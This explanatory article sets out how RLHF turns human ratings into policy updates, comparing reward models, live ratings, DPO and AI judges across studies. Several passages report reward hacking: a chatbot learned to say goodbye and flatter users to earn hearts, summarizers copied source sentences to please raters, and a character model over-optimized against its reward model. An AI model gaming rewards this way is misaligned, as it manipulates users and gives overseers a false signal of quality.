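# Why learned reward models stand between human raters and the policy

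## How a human rating changes a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after they have learned to predict text from a vast amount of writing and to imitate examples of good answers. It suits tasks such as summarizing or giving advice, where people can recognize a good answer but can't write a formula for one.

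Usually, people judge a sample of the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements as a score. The first model then trains to score well. People never see most of the outputs it trains on. Researchers disagree about whether the reward model is necessary. Some methods train on each human rating as it arrives. Others train directly on a stored file of human choices, or have a general language model grade outputs against written criteria. All these methods share much the same few components.

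### The policy

The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and reward, where it means a rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response.

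The model builds a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen. For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. A real answer has dozens or hundreds of tokens, so its probability is tiny, and what matters is whether training raises or lowers it. A human rating changes the model when it directly or indirectly alters the model's parameters so that some responses become more probable and others less.

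### What a rater sees and returns

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves. Summary B leaves those out and mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. A rater reads the post and both summaries and records only which summary is better, a judgment called a comparison.

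Other set-ups ask raters different questions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. Raters could choose one, call them equally good or decline to compare them, and took three to five seconds on average. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four texts, which spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more options. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, describes scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better" in five or eight steps, though developers often reduce the answer to a simple choice before training on it. Raters can also judge a single response, with a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 5.

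People use rating scales inconsistently, which weakens the apparent advantage of a score over a choice, namely that it shows how good a response is. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of expert aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing was both faster and more consistent than rating. In early experiments, Ziegler's team had also found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number.

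Comparisons may work better than numerical scores partly for reasons unrelated to human raters. Christiano and colleagues also ran a test in which a program supplied the task's true numerical reward. On the simulated robots, fitting a model to comparisons still worked much better than fitting it to the numbers, probably because the numbers varied so widely in size. On the video games, neither method was consistently better.

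Comparisons have their own weaknesses. The winner may only be the less bad of two poor answers. Raters also disagree about winners. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four texts themselves, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A comparison can also conflict with the scores people give when they rate each answer alone. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, sometimes singly and sometimes in pairs. The two sets of scores were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side.

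### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance that the rater prefers the higher-scored response rises to about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 88% with a gap of 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

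The model's predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing until someone sets a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the summaries written by the Reddit posters averaged 0. The basic formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is very large, which overstates their reliability. Christiano's team therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of any win at 95%.

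The reward model itself usually begins as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the part that outputs next-token probabilities with a small layer that outputs one number, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains. The model reads the prompt and a response together and returns r. Its training consists of reducing this quantity, the loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

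If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so confident mistakes change the model most. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the result as matching win rates, with the predicted probabilities moving until they agree with the human ones. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.85 points, and a more even split gives a smaller gap.

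### From scores to a changed policy

The second stage trains the policy to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own responses over many prompts. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over responses from the policy, of log(policy's probability / reference model's probability). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. When β is 0.1, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has 0.23 subtracted from its score.

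Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from settling on one narrow kind of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Further from that text, the score can keep rising while real quality falls (over-optimization). In Ziegler's experiments on writing style, raters judged only the style, so the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

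Nobody can list every possible response and compute the average exactly, so the algorithm works from samples. Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice, draw a response from the policy, obtain a score for it, and adjust the parameters to make the response more probable if the score was good and less probable if it was bad, in proportion to the score. If every summary of a post scores between 4 and 6, raw scores would push all of them up, and which gained most would depend heavily on which happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt, removes much of this noise without biasing the result. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that many recent systems compute the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt, which avoids training another model to estimate it.

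The basic update in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) subtracts one half from the predicted chance that a response beats a rival, then multiplies the direction that makes the response more probable by the result. For a summary with a 73% chance of winning, the multiplier is +0.23, and for its rival it is −0.23. Another term restrains the size of the change.

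This calculation uses the score only as a number. The algorithm has to differentiate the policy's probabilities but not whatever produced the score, so the score can come from a reward model, a person, or another language model.

### What "online" and "direct" leave open

Papers sort training methods into online and offline, or direct and not. Each word can hide more than one choice.

One choice is whether to use a separate reward model. "Direct" methods usually don't, and instead put the comparisons straight into the policy's own loss. But "direct" describes the loss, which works on any pair with a winner and a loser, whether a person or a model picked the winner. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, applied one direct loss both to stored human comparisons and to new pairs judged by a separate preference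 model.

Another question is whether the policy trains on stored responses or on fresh ones it has just written, which researchers call "on-policy". Stored responses often come from a different model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that the language model GPT-2 Large gave clearly lower probabilities to texts by another model, PaLM 2 S, than to its own. Even a model's own stored responses become less representative of it as training changes it. Lambert observes that people use "on-policy" more loosely when discussing preference data, to include responses from an earlier version of the model or a closely related one.

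A person, a reward model or an AI judge must then label the fresh responses. Because collecting human labels is slow, experiments sometimes use a model in place of human raters. In Asghari's experiments, the "human" choices came from a large reward model fitted to real human feedback.

"Online" can refer to any of this. The policy trains on fresh responses in every row below, but two of the papers call this offline.

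| Work | Its word | What labels the policy's fresh responses | When the human labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | online | a reward model | throughout training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | offline | a reward model | in large batches, between rounds of training |
| Tang and colleagues | online | a preference model | before training |
| Guo and colleagues | online | an AI judge | not at this stage |
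| Asghari and colleagues | offline | a reward model | before the policy trains (simulated) |

Tang's team uses "offline" in a stricter sense, to mean that the policy trains only on stored responses. A claim that online training beats offline training can therefore be about when the responses were generated in one paper and when humans labeled them in another.

### One post, four routes

Suppose that a rater has read the post about the beach and prefers summary A to summary B.

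With a reward model, the rater's choice between A and B is added to a dataset of similar comparisons. Stiennon's team released 64,832 of them. The reward model is trained on the whole dataset, and then the policy writes a new summary of the post, C, which no person has read. The reward model scores C. If the score is above the baseline, the policy-gradient update makes C more probable, and the process repeats with another summary or another post. The rater's choice affects the policy only by changing the scores that the reward model gives to texts like C.

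A method that learns from live ratings doesn't need the file. The policy writes C, a person immediately reads it and gives it a thumbs up, and the update uses that rating instead of the reward model's score. Training therefore goes only as fast as the person reads. COACH, an earlier method of this kind covered in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, treats a rating as a report of how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour, so the person in effect subtracts the baseline.

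Direct training on stored comparisons needs no summary C. The policy computes the probability of A and of B, the reference model does the same, and the training step reduces a loss. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β × [log(policy's probability of A / reference model's) − log(policy's probability of B / reference model's)])

This is the reward model's loss with a ratio of probabilities in place of the score. The substitution follows from the objective with the KL penalty. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that A wins is 50%. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β at 0.1 the implied chance rises to about 53%. The loss keeps pushing in the same direction, but more weakly as the gap widens.

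With an AI judge, the policy writes two new summaries, C and D, and a general language model receives the post, both summaries and a page of instructions. For Reddit posts, Guo and colleagues used instructions that define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and ask for a "1" or a "2". The program reads the probability the judge gives each digit. It then repeats the query with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the results, because such judges tend to favour one position. If C gets 80% when listed first and 60% when listed second, its preference score is 70% and it wins the pair. Guo's team used such pairs in the DPO loss, with C and D in place of A and B.

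## The case for a reward model: ratings are scarce and training needs many scores

The original argument for a reward model rests on speed, because a computer can generate behaviour and learn from it much faster than a person can watch it. Reinforcement learning systems in 2017 often needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues wrote that "using human feedback directly as a reward function is prohibitively expensive" for such systems. The amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude, so they fitted a reward model.

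### A few hours of human time

The team tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. They hid the real score from the policy, so it could learn the goal only from people's choices between short clips. Raters made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. On the robot tasks, the results nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on the games were weaker. Most policies improved a good deal, but the one playing Qbert never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the game's own score, because a policy early in training rarely passes another car by chance, and raters gave it credit for getting closer.

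Each game run lasted 50 million timesteps, which is about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The computer finished a run in roughly a day. A person scoring all of it would have to watch at nearly 40 times normal speed or delay training for months. The clips in 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. Christiano's team put the share of behaviour that people judged at less than 1% in one version of the paper and at about 0.1% in the published abstract.

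The money worked out similarly. By the team's estimate, 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. At the same wage, watching one whole run would cost about $6,700. In some earlier experiments the policy had learned only while a person was giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues thought infeasible for games like these. (TAMER, an earlier system that did model its trainer's ratings, handled much simpler tasks.)

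OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. Writing a reward formula for the flip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant result.

The saving depends on people continuing to label as the policy improves. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, when the policy could barely play, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless identical volleys. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore spread the labels over the whole run, collecting them less often as training went on.

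### Two million episodes of text

A language model has a head start on an untrained Atari player because it can already write. Ziegler and colleagues still trained each policy on 2 million episodes, each consisting of a prompt and one response. For two style tasks, continuing a story cheerfully or with vivid physical detail, 5,000 human labels were enough, and increasing the number to 20,000 made no clear difference. For summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, they collected up to 60,000 labels.

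They did not report the time per label, so the hours below assume 30 seconds for each text. That is quick for a rater who must also read a post of up to 500 tokens.

| | Human labels | Episodes per label | Texts people read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style tasks | 5,000 | 400 | 20,000 | 167 |
| Summaries | 60,000 | 33 | 240,000 | 2,000 |
| If a person scored every episode | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 | 16,667 |

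The last row is about eight years of full-time work for one person. For summaries, people read about an eighth as much as they would have without a reward model, rather than the thirty-third that the number of episodes per label suggests, because each label was a choice among four texts. Raters also did somewhat more work than the table shows, because they answered extra test questions and the labeling company threw out the work of those who did badly.

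Hiring more raters would shorten the calendar time, but training would still have to wait for ratings on each batch. In the summary tasks, the policy trained on batches of 512 episodes, or about 3,900 batches per run. Even if 512 people were on call and rated each batch in one minute, training would pause for a total of about 65 hours.

The case for a reward model assumes that its scores are a fair substitute for human ratings. Ziegler's team tested this by replacing the human with a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative. They compared a policy trained on the program's own scores with one trained on scores from a reward model, which was itself trained only on the program's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the second policy did nearly as well as the first. This is a best case, because real raters are less consistent than a program.

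The team also tested whether labels need to keep arriving during training. Before the nth episode, their system required this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

Raters supplied some labels before training began and the rest during it. A quarter of the way through training, they had supplied 44% of the labels due during training, and by halfway they had supplied 75%. If they fell behind, training paused. The team refitted the reward model 19 times during training, each time on every label collected so far.

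Continuing to collect labels during training made no difference on the style tasks, where raters split 50–50 between the two versions on cheerfulness and 52–48 on description. For summaries, they preferred the policy trained with continuing labels 64% of the time on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% on news. Perhaps style is easier to learn, since pretrained language models can recognize a cheerful sentence after very few examples. But the evidence on summaries is noisy. In the same comparisons, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts. Repeating runs with human raters is expensive, and the researchers warned that continuing labels' apparent advantage on an automatic measure of word overlap might also be largely noise.

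Labeling during training also caused trouble. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole system, and by the time the labeling company spotted a careless rater, some of that person's answers had already shaped the reward model. This hurt the summaries. The policies copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time, and raters preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. The researchers suspected that some raters just checked for copied sentences, a fast way to confirm that a summary was accurate, and that the rush of live labeling had kept the research team from noticing. They recommended collecting labels in large batches between rounds of training, as Stiennon's team did the following year. A reward model makes that possible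 because it can keep scoring summaries while people check the next batch.

The shortage of labels also helps explain why the reward model is a separate network. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train a single network as both policy and reward model, which would have saved computation and might have kept the reward model as capable as the policy. These attempts failed because there were 2 million episodes for training the policy but at most 60,000 labels for training the reward model. The shared network needed many passes over the labels to keep predicting them well, and it overfitted.

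### One heart per thousand messages

Ratings are scarce even for chatbots with millions of users, because users rarely rate answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can press and hold on a message to leave a heart. About 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained in batches of 128, so if each example had needed a live reaction, only about one batch in eight would have contained a heart. The absence of a heart is also weak evidence that an answer was bad, since nearly all good answers don't get one either.

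One reason for choosing hearts over other reactions was that they correlated more strongly with users coming back. If a user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The correlation may not be causal, since cheerful people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

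To build the reward model, the team collected a million messages, each with the conversation leading up to it. A million messages of ordinary traffic would include about a thousand hearts, too few to learn much from, so the team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%, or 100,000. Ordinary traffic produces that many in about 100 million messages. The team then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict the probability that a message would get a heart. Given one new message that got a heart and one that didn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

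A heart is a weaker label than a comparison because it concerns one response in one conversation, and the user never saw an alternative. A delighted user may also be reacting to an earlier answer or to the subject. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a public dataset of comparisons, deleted one response from each pair at random, and labeled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

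Next they checked the predictions against live tests already run with real users on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get more hearts. The reward model scored each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts from live users. With ten data points, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end.

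Finally, the team trained three chatbots on the scores. They used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each chatbot then answered about a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
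| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the aggressive one. The 9.7% gain is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034), while the 28% gain is very clear. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat.

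It also began to say goodbye for no reason. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The aggressive version picked up phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and again each time the user typed more. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The safety and helpfulness scores didn't prevent this because the system added the three goals together, so a gain in hearts could offset a loss elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

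The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can turn a very sparse reaction into a usable training signal. It doesn't show whether a reward model is the only way to do this, since none of the three versions learned from the hearts by another method.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, is more cautious about training on reactions. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers built similar predictors of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, but judged them unsuitable for direct training. Users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and gave the thumbs up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs up also went to flattery at the end of a conversation, much as the hearts did. The main training scores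 came instead from a reward model fitted to comparisons by trained annotators, whose work the company could check.

### What else the scores are good for

A model that can score any response is useful for more than filling in for absent raters. Some of its other uses don't require a reward model, which weakens the case for building one instead of training the policy directly on stored comparisons.

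Training a reward model allows each label to be reused many times. In Christiano's Atari experiments, the reward model processed about one stored comparison for every ten steps of play, or about 900 uses per comparison over a run. A live thumbs up typically feeds a single update. But DPO can also reuse its comparisons as often as the developer likes, and the same data can train next year's policy. Reuse is therefore an advantage over live ratings, but hardly one over direct methods such as DPO. The reward model's distinctive contribution is that it can score responses that aren't in the comparison data.

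A reward model also helps when feedback is slow, as in advertising. An advertiser learns how often people click on a text only after many people have seen it. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to past ads that differed only in their wording, treating the one with more clicks as the winner. The reward model could then score new wording instantly during training. Over ten weeks and nearly 35,000 advertisers, the ad-writing model trained on these scores raised click rates by 6.7% compared with a model trained to imitate good ads.

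At Alibaba, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, faced the same delayed clicks but thought them too slow and noisy to fit a good reward model, so they used DPO on stored results. Their first attempt, with 50,000 pairs, lost to human-written product titles more often than it won. Many titles had too few views to show reliably which was better. They then weighted each pair by the size of the difference in clicks and by whether the same title also won in a duplicate test. After this and a change in how they generated candidates, click rates were 1.11% higher than for the human titles. That isn't comparable with Facebook's 6.7%, which had a different baseline, and neither team tried the other's method on its own data. Still, Chen's result makes it hard to argue that delayed feedback requires a reward model. A direct method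 avoids the wait because it needs no new scores, but it learns only from texts that people have already seen.

Instant scores also let training run unattended, so mistakes can go unnoticed. One night a bug in Ziegler's code reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent because the KL penalty was reversed too, but the policy learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, which raters had been told to mark very low. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They proposed giving raters a way to stop the process, like the cord that any worker can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

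Combining several goals is easier with reward models. When Han and colleagues raised the weight on hearts from 0.1 to 0.3, they needed another training run but no new labels. A direct method can also combine goals by mixing datasets or weighting pairs, as Chen's team did. Nie and colleagues used DPO this way for what they call "a small patch", training on a modest set of comparisons about safety and image generation to fix urgent problems. But a single comparison can involve two goals. If a rater picks the kinder of two answers over the more accurate one, the label already includes a decision about how much accuracy matters. Separate reward models score both answers on both qualities and leave that decision to the developer. Stored comparisons would allow the same flexibility only if raters had judged each quality separately.

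A direct loss can also discard information that a reward model supplies. Nie's team compared two ways of training on fresh responses, using the same starting model and data. The DPO loss uses only which response won, while GRPO, a policy-gradient method, used the score of every sampled response. In a live test, GRPO did 1.52% better on a measure of how many users engaged, probably because the scores gave it finer guidance.

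Reward models can also check a new policy before release. Han's team proposed, given the correlation of 0.95, holding back any version of the chatbot with a lower predicted heart rate, alongside separate checks on safety and accuracy. The developer doesn't have to train against the reward model to use it this way, so a policy trained with DPO can take the same test. Keeping the reward model out of training also avoids over-optimizing the policy against the model used to check it. Over-optimization affected the twelfth version of Meta's character model, which beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model tested on prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The win rate on prompts from internal testers, only 43.7%, had been a sign of the problem. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as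 a warning.

The last use is choosing among several responses. In *PushGen* (2025), a system for writing phone notifications about short videos, a language model drafts messages in different styles and a reward model with 300 million parameters picks one. Nie's team used selection to make training data. Their model wrote several answers to a user's message, the reward model kept the best one if it scored above a threshold, and they trained the next version to imitate it. They used their predictors of thumbs up and continued conversation for this selection. A biased score does less damage here because it only affects which of an existing model's answers is chosen.

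A policy trained with DPO could also rank answers, using the probability ratio from its loss as the score. But computing that ratio requires running a reference model of the same size over every candidate. For a chatbot like Han's, that would be a second 70-billion-parameter model, while the heart predictor has 8 billion parameters.

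## The case for learning from live ratings without a reward model

A product with enough users can avoid the shortage of ratings that led Christiano's and Ziegler's teams to build reward models. If people react to most of what the policy produces, each reaction can serve as the reward for the output that caused it, and a model that predicts reactions may only add errors. Before chatbots, researchers who taught robots and game-playing programs by hand already disagreed about whether to model the trainer.

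### What a trainer means by "good"

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) chose to model the trainer's feedback. In their system, TAMER, a person watches a program act and presses one key for good and another for bad. TAMER fits a model that predicts this feedback for any action in any situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up rewards over future steps, as most reinforcement learning does, because an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences before pressing the key. It can also keep acting on its predictions after the trainer has left.

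Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game. Methods that learn without a human trainer eventually cleared far more, up to hundreds of thousands of lines, but the best of them had learned almost nothing in their first hundred games. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the program improves. If so, the feedback that TAMER learns to predict keeps changing.

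In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with people hired through an online marketplace. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, and rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise and treats). The dog followed a script in which it behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. If feedback depended only on the action, the three groups should have given similar ratings to the first step of that round.

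| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked across the forbidden squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: took the long way round | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a dog for the step if it had previously done worse, and to mark the other dogs down for the same step. A model that assigns the step one fixed score cannot match both reactions.

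COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan's team built on this result, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the policy takes action a now and then acts as usual. V(s) is the expected total reward if it acts as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

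Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 0, 5 and 10. When the policy nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5. Once the policy nearly always picks the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, and the best action's advantage has shrunk to almost zero. Some useful ways of training follow the same pattern. The trainer rewards a clumsy attempt early on, stops rewarding it later, and gradually reduces praise for anything the learner has mastered.

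The dog experiment fits the formula only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual slow route has an advantage of zero, yet people rated it −18.3 on average. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

If feedback is at least close to an advantage, a policy-gradient method can use it as it stands:

change in parameters = learning rate × feedback × gradient of log(policy's probability of the action)

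Live ratings can train the policy directly, without a second model to estimate them. MacGlashan's team tried this on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while one of the researchers gave ratings of +1, −1 or +4 on a game controller. Because people take a moment to react, the program applied each rating to the decision made 0.2 seconds earlier, and more weakly to decisions before that. The weight halved about every 0.45 seconds further back for a rating of +1 or −1, but only about every four minutes for a +4, so one press could reward a whole sequence of actions. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

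TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and then taught it to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded that once, and the robot started to move. That reward was smaller than the one TAMER had learned to predict for staying still, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive rating makes the rated action more probable.

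These were demonstrations by a trainer who knew the algorithm, and the team reported no success rates. The forgetting also comes from fitting a model to ratings on an absolute scale. A reward model fitted to comparisons should be less prone to this, because a rater whose standards have risen can still pick the better of two clips. COACH is a stronger argument against predicting ratings than against reward models in general.

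*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network whose only input was raw images from the video game Minecraft. Two of the researchers taught it to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, with fewer than 100 ratings and 10 to 15 minutes of training. The network had a head start because most of it had already been trained, without ratings, to compress images of the room. The program also stored each rated stretch of behaviour and trained on it repeatedly, correcting for how the policy had changed since, so a live rating could be used for more than one update.

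People don't need to think in advantages for the method to work. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy in tasks where early rewards should count for more than late ones. They proved that a corrected version converges whether the feedback is the advantage, a plain reward for each step, or 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong one. The proof assumes that the trainer sticks to one of these kinds of feedback.

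### Cursor Tab: learning when to show nothing

In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, the users take the place of the single trainer. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

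Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is to use a separate model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a small statistical model to score each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Nobody outside the company knew exactly what the score predicted, but Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance of acceptance. If so, it was a very simple reward model used as a filter.

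Cursor trained the policy itself to make this decision. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion earns +0.05 on average when p is 0.3, which is better than silence, but −0.05 when p is 0.2. A policy that maximizes this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer who preferred a threshold of 40% would use +0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

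The developer doesn't need to estimate p for this calculation, but Jackson and colleagues presume that the network learns some internal representation of it. The policy may therefore still contain a predictor of acceptance, which can use everything the policy has learned about code instead of 11 features.

The policy gradient is accurate only for suggestions that the current policy produced, so each update makes the existing data stale. Cursor then has to release the new version, wait for reactions and train again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab gets 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per cycle. Ziegler's team trained each policy on 2 million episodes, and Tab gets that many requests in about seven minutes.

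The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before. The new model would show 79, and users would still accept about 30 but reject about 49, down from 70. Almost all of this improvement comes from removing suggestions people didn't want. A good filter might have achieved the same, and Cursor didn't publish a comparison with one.

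### Composer: longer tasks and more ways to cheat

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. Most of Composer's training uses simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that live training avoids the need to simulate that person because the users are real.

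Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' behaviour into rewards, updates the model, and runs automatic tests to catch anything that has got worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3% less time. These gains are modest, and Cursor gave no margins of error.

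The reward is noisier than Tab's. A user in a hurry may keep a bad edit, and a user whose plans change may delete a good one, so a small batch of reactions is weak evidence of which behaviour to encourage. Jackson and colleagues found that they needed large batches to see progress even when the data came from the current model. They expected older data to make training harder still and to increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

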